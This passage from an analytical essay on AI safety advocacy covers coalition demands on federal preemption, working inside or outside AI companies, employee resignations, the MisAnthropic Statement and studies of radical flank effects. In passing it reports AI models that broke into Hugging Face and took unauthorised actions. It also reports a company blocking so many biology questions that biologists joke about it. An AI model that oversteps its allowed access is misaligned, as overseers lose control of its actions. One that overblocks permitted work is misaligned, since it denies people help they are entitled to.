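They called whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots worthwhile but left both out of the minimum. Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed anyway, and the third condition helps explain how they could. A children's advocate loses nothing from a frontier AI law that leaves state laws in place, and can support it as a favour to an ally while continuing to work in the states. Members of a blocking coalition may therefore be able to support a law together without agreeing on everything it should contain, as long as it does not override the laws they care about.

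However, fewer organisations backed the positive demand. Only eight of the twenty that signed in September had also signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act. None of the big unions from June signed again, but several AI safety groups signed that had not done so in June, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The unions did not necessarily object, since the organisers may have invited different groups or had little time. But unions had less reason to sign a letter about audits and catastrophic risk than one defending state laws on jobs, civil rights and much else.

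The conditions also show how far apart the various proposals remained.

| Proposal | Federal rules for frontier AI | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published safety plans and licensed audits every six months | No enforcement of laws specifically regulating AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits | No new duties for developers in those areas |
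| Senate talks, September | Proof of reasonable precautions on request, and government testing | No enforcement of state laws on certain model risks |
| Coalition letter, September | Binding government standards and compulsory independent audits | States may add stricter rules |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI used to build AI | Stricter state laws remain |

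All five would have increased federal oversight. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Preemption and the question of who would write the standards were much bigger obstacles. That month, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures, including outside audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The coalition's first two conditions would have made such measures mandatory.

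### After the election

The Democratic victory in November moved the House bill towards the coalition's position. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand and add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. So the groups that refused the June draft have received a better offer from the same congresswoman they had attacked in advertisements. That weakens Leicht's warning in Trahan's case, though nobody can count the other politicians who may have decided to avoid the subject.

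The better offer is so far only a summary, which Trahan released without Obernolte's support. A floor would also leave courts or officials to decide which state laws count as more protective. That is easy if a state raises a fine, but harder if it replaces one kind of audit with another.

The Senate talks had produced no law by early December, and both parties were looking to the new Congress. Cruz, who will lose the Commerce Committee chair in January, told reporters he hoped Republicans and Democrats could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised comprehensive legislation covering national security, workers and consumers. Broad legislation might bring the unions back, but it would still have to get past a filibuster and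 Trump, who said in September that existing powers were adequate.

State governments may also be less united than they were against the moratorium. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children, but agreed that the federal government should oversee national and international risks. Republicans could therefore offer strict federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for sole federal authority over it. Many governors might accept, but the September signatories would have to refuse or give up their third condition.

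## Working with AI companies, inside and outside

Besides working through Congress, advocates can try to change what AI companies do, either through access to the people who run them (an inside strategy) or through public pressure (an outside strategy). The same terms describe dealings with officials. Four advocacy groups used an outside strategy on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Many people who work for the companies also fear that danger.

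### What cooperation gives and what it costs

Outsiders' main disadvantage is a lack of information. According to its chief executive, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Anyone the company gave early access could study the models' dangers months before the public knew what they could do.

Testing also depends on access to companies' models. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, says it refuses money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free computing on their models. It could hardly do its work without this support, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw it.

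Employees can influence a company's practice directly, in a way that outside campaigners can't. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He was speaking only for himself, but he mentioned that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Readers can't know what he would have written otherwise, though this doesn't mean anyone censored him.

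A company can also offer to stop opposing an advocacy group. OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media had each proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of AI, but in January 2026 they agreed to back a single one. Neither then had to pay for a campaign against the other, but Common Sense Media had publicly allied itself with a company whose products it might later need to criticise.

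The most obvious drawback of cooperating with AI companies is that it can keep people quiet. The blogger Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. A critic alleges in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after an outcry over similar ones at OpenAI. Even without a contract, an advocate who depends on a company may stay quiet to keep getting invitations.

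Ties to a company make an advocate's silence hard to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's decision was reckless. An independent group criticises 80 percent of reckless decisions and 10 percent of sound ones. If it criticises this decision, the reader's estimate should rise to 89 percent, and if it stays quiet, the estimate should fall to 18 percent. Suppose a group with ties to the company criticises only a quarter as often, which is 20 percent of reckless decisions and 2.5 percent of sound ones. Its criticism should still raise the estimate to 89 percent, but its silence should lower it only to 45 percent. People should therefore take criticism from groups with ties to a company seriously but infer very little from their silence.

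An advocate can lose credibility without taking a company's money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the Substack author Kevin Bass that METR has a conflict of interest because its funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Protos did not check the claim, and Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and don't benefit him personally. Bass's post drew nearly five million views.

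Meanwhile, if the company can point to respected safety researchers on its staff and outside evaluators with access to its models, legislators may see less need to act. An evaluator can limit this effect by insisting on the right to publish bad results, though an employee usually can't.

### The case for working inside

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, has argued that moderates have better incentives to reason well than radicals do. Moderates, in his sense, try to get AI companies to adopt safety measures that are fairly easy to adopt, while radicals want burdensome restrictions such as a halt. Moderates have to persuade engineers who know the technology and will notice a mistake. Bad arguments from radicals may survive longer because they mostly address politicians and the public, who can't easily check technical details.

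Feedback from company staff helps moderates more on technical questions, such as whether a monitoring system would catch a misbehaving model, than on whether the company should be building the model at all. Engineers will find the flaws in a monitoring plan, but most of them have already decided to work there, and a moderate who keeps telling them they should stop may not get another meeting. Staff can therefore correct a moderate's details without examining the assumptions they share with each other.

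Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a different case for working inside, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He made this argument in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was accusing Anthropic of drifting from its principles. The blogger Zvi published the reply and summarised both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

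Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety. The company delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, blocked so many biology questions that biologists joke about it, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. These decisions are reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles, but they do little to show that others will copy it. Amodei wrote that competitors advertise their more permissive treatment of biology, and that as far as he knew Anthropic was still the only frontier company with its restriction on Chinese-controlled customers. Published safety policies are better evidence that others will follow Anthropic, since several competitors had them before SB 53 made them compulsory.

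Employees can also act together across companies. On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were particularly worried that recursive self-improvement would move faster than people could understand or control.

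*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces that day's list of 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously. Some may simply value their privacy, but the anonymous signatures suggest that executives' approval didn't make everyone feel safe.

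The statement shows that insiders can have a credibility outsiders lack. When chief scientists at rival companies say that nobody has the tools to slow down, a legislator can't dismiss the problem as something invented by people who don't understand the technology. A company that slowed down alone would let less careful rivals catch up, so it makes sense for employees to ask a government to build something that would bind all the companies.

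But the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Executives could sign without changing their plans, as Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could when they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

The companies responded to some extent. By September more than 1,300 employees had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, attributes these steps partly to the employees' concerns. OpenAI then began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared.

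### The case for leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

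Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is also the main objection to the inside strategy. Staff at every company can reason that a worse company would take the lead if they stopped. If they all believe this, they keep racing, even those who would prefer that nobody did. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because the race was happening anyway, or use the moment to call for different conditions.

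Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer Coxon, whose complaint was more about the race than about Anthropic's position in it.

Two senior colleagues supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees worried more. Both still worked at Anthropic, so their statements are evidence that employees there can sometimes speak out. Their support also made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled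 former employee.

Other departures followed. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for a change in the industry's culture as well as its rules. Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about extinction, which makes his criticism useful to people who think such fears are overblown. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

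In October, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. Whether that is good advice depends a lot on the job. Coxon and O'Callahan had worked on making AI more capable or cheaper to run, so by leaving they at least stopped contributing to what they feared. Robinson wrote reports that told the public about a model's dangers, and his successor might write blander ones. The advice makes sense for someone like Robinson only if safety staff do more to make a company look responsible than to make its models safe, or if their departure would put enough pressure on the company to outweigh the lost work.

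It is hard to predict how much pressure a public resignation will create. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was far better known than Coxon, but his departure in May 2024 amid disputes over safety drew less attention. Coxon resigned after a summer of AI hacks, when the public was more ready to listen. A researcher who plans to make one dramatic exit has reason to wait for such a moment, though waiting can also be a convenient excuse for staying.

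If everyone who worries about AI left the AI companies, nobody inside could confirm the next warning the way Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's. But they spoke up because he had left. A movement probably benefits from having people both inside and outside the companies, provided that those inside are willing to speak.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

AI safety advocates also disagree about how to treat the companies themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* describes a debate between those who want to persuade developers to stop and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. The second group has usually considered Anthropic the most responsible developer. An unusually mixed alliance attacked that view on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public.

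*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. Its signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, even as it warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They accuse the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. According to an introduction, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

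The statement has no named author. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety described itself as joining the coalition in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), but six days later it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

Many of the first signatories want AI development to slow down or stop, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and the leaders of PauseAI. But *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also points to Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who became a leading voice in the movement to speed up AI under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild and Tim Estes, chairman of the socially conservative Alliance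 for a Better Future. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, says the signatories disagree about almost everything else.

They probably also disagree about what they signed. Soares thinks no company racing to superintelligence can be safe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who is not among the launch signatories, has criticised Anthropic's safety work for concentrating on future catastrophes and neglecting the harm chatbots do now. Someone with either view could agree that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

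The charge of "self-serving regulation" covers an even wider disagreement. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of supporting rules it already meets and resisting those that would constrain it. Sacks's complaint is that Anthropic wants too much regulation, while the Center's is that it wants too little. An accelerationist and a supporter of a pause can both sign the charge, but they could not agree on a bill to fix it. The signatories form a blocking coalition held together partly by conflating the two complaints. They don't need to agree on a remedy because they ask for no particular law and make no specific request of investors.

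Some signatories may also have commercial motives. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and several others run or fund businesses built on open AI models. This is a reason to check the charges independently, though it doesn't make them false.

**Racing to self-improvement.** Much of the evidence that Anthropic is pursuing self-improvement comes from its own documents. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improvement in public but boast of it to investors as a competitive advantage. Amodei defends the company with his race to the top argument, that if influence requires being at the frontier, Anthropic has to use the methods that keep it there. This explains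 the behaviour but doesn't remove the danger, and Coxon rejected the argument when he resigned.

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without adequate protections, even if this meant pausing while competitors went ahead. It weakened this pledge in February 2026 by dropping the unilateral promise. It will now consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Anthropic's new commitments: public risk reports every three to six months, outside review in some circumstances, and matching or exceeding competitors' safety efforts.

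Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The pledge is clearly weaker on the point that matters most to people who want a halt, because a company that is behind, or thinks it is, no longer has to stop. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed it with Time magazine and denied that it was a U-turn.

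**Self-serving lobbying.** The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and other bills, and privately argued for federal law to override state law. Anthropic's record on state bills is mixed, since it cautiously supported the amended SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. This is plausible because the last cuts to the bill came out of talks with the governor's administration, but that doesn't show how hard Anthropic pushed.

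The charge about preemption has better support. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Zvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. A spokesperson defended its contents as "sensible policies", according to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The draft would also have let regulators block the most dangerous models, a power Amodei had publicly called for in June. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

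That reply predates the MisAnthropic Statement. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Buyers had little time to react to a statement published the day before, and most were probably more interested in revenue. The signatories had a better chance of influencing people who might work for Anthropic or take its money.

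Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations privately agreed with the statement but didn't sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. He didn't name them, and he had an interest in making support look wider than the list of signatories. A missing signature is weak evidence of fear, because others had different reasons for not signing. The researcher Nathan Lambert said he found the text too strong. Calvin was not among the launch signatories either, although he had criticised Anthropic under his own name a month before.

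The financial ties are real, however. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the sale has made those shares much easier to turn into grants. Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. But the Center for AI Safety overstates the ties when it calls Anthropic's leaders "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field, since Coefficient Giving has directed more than half a billion dollars to the field.

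Leicht expected many employees of AI companies to start giving too, and warned that only a handful of advocacy organisations were able to use the money. A group could accept such gifts and still criticise Anthropic, particularly if it had many other donors and published its criticisms before applying for the next grant. But if most groups come to rely on the same few donors, outsiders will have trouble telling whether those groups agree with Anthropic or are reluctant to offend it.

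### Bargaining with industry over the climate

American environmentalists tried a large-scale bargain with industry in 2007, when the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership with companies such as General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy. The partners proposed a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. Many permits would be free at first to ease the cost. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill that drew heavily on their plan, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

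The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that the partnership had relied too much on insider deals. Its members hoped that corporate support would bring Republican votes, but Republican politicians were increasingly answering to conservative activists and voters who opposed any such law. The environmental groups had no comparable national movement to push back. Skocpol thought a better plan would return the money from permits to the public in equal payments, so that ordinary people had a reason to defend the plan.

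Her explanation is hard to test, because a mass movement might have failed too. The country was in a deep recession, health care had taken up much of Congress's time, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Critics also sometimes understate what the partnership achieved, since it helped get a complicated and costly bill through the House.

AI governance advocates face a similar problem in the Senate, where they still need Republican votes. Anthropic's endorsement helped make SB 53 look workable to a Democratic governor who worried about burdening the industry. Its support may do little to persuade Republican senators who answer to Trump's voters, especially while the company is fighting the administration in court over the military's use of its models.

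## How radical demands and tactics affect moderate groups

In November 2022 members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Campaigners who lobby for the same cause often worry that the public will blame them for such protests, but the protests might also make them look reasonable. The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radical groups cause in support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive when that support rises and negative when it falls.

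A group can be radical in its demands or in its tactics, and one doesn't imply the other. MIRI and ControlAI want superintelligence banned, but they pursue a ban by writing books and meeting legislators. Someone who blocked the gate of a data center to demand published safety plans would be using radical tactics for a modest demand. Most AI groups that people call radical are radical only in their demands, so studies of road blockades may have little bearing on them.

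### How a radical group could help or hurt

Suppose a voter reads about activists who smash windows and then about a group that holds lawful marches for the same cause. The marchers may seem more reasonable than they would have on their own (a contrast effect), or the voter may put both groups in the same category and dislike both (guilt by association). The result probably depends on how distinct the groups look, so moderates have a reason to distance themselves from radicals, and their opponents have a reason to link the two.

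Radicals can also create bargaining pressure without changing anybody's opinion. A company may grant a moderate group's request because it wants disruption to stop. Suppose blockades cost the company $10 million a year and independent audits would cost $4 million a year. Agreeing to audits then saves money only if it reduces the cost of blockades by more than 40 percent. Activists who will accept only a complete halt have no reason to end their blockades when the company agrees to audits, although some of their supporters might stop taking part.

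Finally, radicals can draw attention to an issue, and moderates can then use that attention. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Rogers calls the tactic unpopular but credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue. Insulate Britain declared that it had failed, while moderate groups made progress and won policy changes.

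### Experiments on demands and tactics

Most research on radical flanks can't separate the effects of radical demands from those of radical tactics, because real radical groups tend to have both. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that varied demands and tactics separately.

The first experiment had 1,116 American participants, recruited equally from Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each read about two animal rights groups in turn. Participants read different descriptions of the first group. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the use of animal products. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or a mix of blocking traffic, throwing animal blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence. The second group had moderate demands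 and tactics, and everyone read the same description of it. Participants rated their support for each group on a seven-point scale.

| Change in the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics instead of moderate ones | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| Radical demands instead of moderate ones | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | No detectable change, about 5.1 in both cases |

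Radical demands reduced support for the radical group about twice as much as radical tactics did, but only radical tactics increased support for the moderate group. That increase was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

A second experiment, with 1,656 participants, gave similar results for the climate movement. When the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Willingness to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1. It made no detectable difference to the moderate group whether the radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year or phase out some uses over fifteen years.

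Simpson and colleagues explain the gains as a contrast effect. Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and therefore supported it more. The researchers suspect that tactics matter more than demands because the public trusts actions more than carefully written statements of aims.

The results also suggest that a radical group helps moderates less when both its tactics and its demands are radical. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 5.1 points when the radical group's demands were moderate, but by only 2.6 points when its demands were also radical. The animal rights experiment showed the same pattern. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, so this is weak evidence at best.

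The researchers acknowledge that their design makes people more likely to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both groups within minutes, whereas newspaper readers might hear about them weeks apart and remember only that climate activists throw stones. The experiments also didn't include opponents trying to convince people that the two groups were the same. And they compared the effect of a radical group with that of a second moderate group, so they don't show whether moderates do better beside a radical group than alone.

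Two of the same researchers had earlier found that radical tactics reduce support for the movements that use them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia, on protests that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Such tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

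### How far the experiments conflict

These findings are compatible where they concern different groups, because a blockade can reduce support for its organisers while slightly increasing support for a moderate group in the same movement. The experimental evidence for the loss of support is fairly consistent. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two more studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists.

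It is much less certain whether radical tactics help moderate groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no increase in support for a moderate climate group after people read about blockades and damage to infrastructure. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it mainly lowered support for the radicals.

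The studies disagree most about whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. *The activist's dilemma* found a loss of support for the cause in most of its experiments, and *Extreme Protest Tactics* found a loss of support for policies such as a carbon tax. Simpson's experiments and the two studies in Anthropocene Magazine found no such loss. This is the most important question for an advocacy group, because a slightly better reputation does not make up for lower public support for the law it wants.

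### Evidence from real movements

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of money given to American civil rights groups, and he expanded the study into a book in 1988. Many people believed that Black militants had turned white Americans against the whole movement. Haines reasoned that if they had, outside donations to moderate groups should have fallen. He collected figures for 1952 to 1970 on seven organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

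Outside income for the moderate groups generally rose from 1957 on. After 1965 it fell for the two most radical groups, which suggests donors were choosing the moderates over the radicals. Haines also argued that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met long-standing demands of moderate groups when officials feared something worse. That would be an example of bargaining pressure.

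The evidence has large gaps. Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46 percent of the income data was estimated or missing. Haines credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, but neither was among the seven organisations in the data. Donations might also have risen because the movement was winning, or because marches and court cases had made segregation a national issue. Since the radical groups differed from the moderates in both aims and methods, the figures can't show whether it was their aims or their methods that influenced donors.

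Social Change Lab tested for a flank effect by having the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil's M25 protests. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

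Most of the rise in support probably had causes other than greater awareness. On the survey's scales, each additional point of awareness was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for an increase in support of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. The COP27 climate summit was taking place during the same fortnight and may explain much of the rest. Asking about the two groups together in the first survey could also have created a contrast between them.

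Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant. There were also signs of polarisation. Greater awareness tended to go with lower support among people who already disliked Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among people who liked it.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined the group's whole three-year campaign and found that it had not turned the British public against cutting net emissions to zero. Just Stop Oil received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but newspapers wrote mainly about disruption and crime. The *Daily Mail* called its members "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on them. The coverage nevertheless forced politicians to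 take a public position on new oil and gas licences, the subject of the group's specific demand. A single demand that fits in a headline may help a group when reporters have little interest in its reasons.

Flank effects may also fade quickly. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They tested whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. In the month after coverage of Last Generation increased, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did comments on left-leaning news sites, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. The gains disappeared over longer periods.

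People who comment on news articles are an unusual group, and Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. But if radical protest does mainly alienate the right, an average across all voters would understate the problem for American AI bills, which need Republican votes in the Senate.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI, which started in 2023, has groups in more than 15 countries. It wants an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep it safe. It uses conventional methods such as marches, petitions and meetings with politicians, and Transformer reports that PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with the same aim.

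In the terms of Simpson's experiments, PauseAI combines a radical demand with moderate tactics. That combination did not help the moderate group in the experiments. But PauseAI's demand may not seem radical to the public. In an American poll from August 2023, 58 percent supported a six-month pause, whereas few people would want to give up all fossil fuels within a year. A pause is far more radical to the executives and legislators who would have to impose one, and the experiments didn't test how such people respond.

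Stop AI is radical in both its demands and its tactics. It wants a permanent ban and uses nonviolent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down those offices because someone described as a senior member of Stop AI had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

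In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Climate activists had used hunger strikes to pressure governments, but the AI strikers addressed AI companies directly. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer he had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. A hunger strike is drastic, but it harms only the striker and disrupts very little, so it falls outside the definition of extreme protest in *The activist's dilemma*. Studies of vandalism and blockades are therefore a poor guide to its effects.

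Trazzi later organised a march to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Estimates of attendance range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred, so PauseAI and its allies do not yet draw the large crowds that gained Fridays for Future attention through lawful protest.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years.

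PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all other violence, intimidation and harassment. People across the AI safety community also condemned it quickly. Many people outside the community were less disturbed. Transformer reported that some cheered the attacker on, including Instagram users whose profiles showed their full names.

The case shows that a group can't fully control its reputation. PauseAI had banned illegal acts, but anybody could join its server, and an opponent can draw a connection from the 34 messages alone. Moderate groups sometimes try to prevent such connections by cutting ties early. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that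 the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the danger.

The attack evidently did not make Congress unwilling to work on AI safety. Less than two months later, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed compulsory audits of frontier developers. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what they or their colleagues would have done without the attack.

None of the studies described above measured a flank effect in AI policy, and people who discuss the subject mostly draw on the climate and civil rights movements. Researchers could easily adapt Simpson's method by describing a group that demands either audits or a ban, and that either marches or blocks doors, and then asking people for their views of a moderate group and a specific bill. Running the same test on legislative staff would be harder but more useful.

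### Whether to build a mass movement

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, made an influential case for public advocacy in 2023. Elmore argued that AI safety groups were using only half of the available methods because they had concentrated on research, jobs at companies and quiet work with officials. Elmore also argued that the public could now understand the issue, and pointed to polls showing that most people wanted AI to develop slowly. Advocacy, in Elmore's view, was cheap and could draw on people who would never have become researchers.

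Much of Elmore's argument depends on bargaining pressure. In the animal movement, the Humane League campaigns against the meat company Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute welcomes Tyson's investment in alternatives to conventional meat. More radical activists break into farms to film conditions. Companies make concessions to the moderates because the alternative is worse, and in Elmore's experience radical vegans help the "reasonable ones" gain access to institutions. Similarly, an AI company under public pressure might be eager to let outside evaluators test its models. Elmore also expected the demand for a pause to make milder rules look more moderate.

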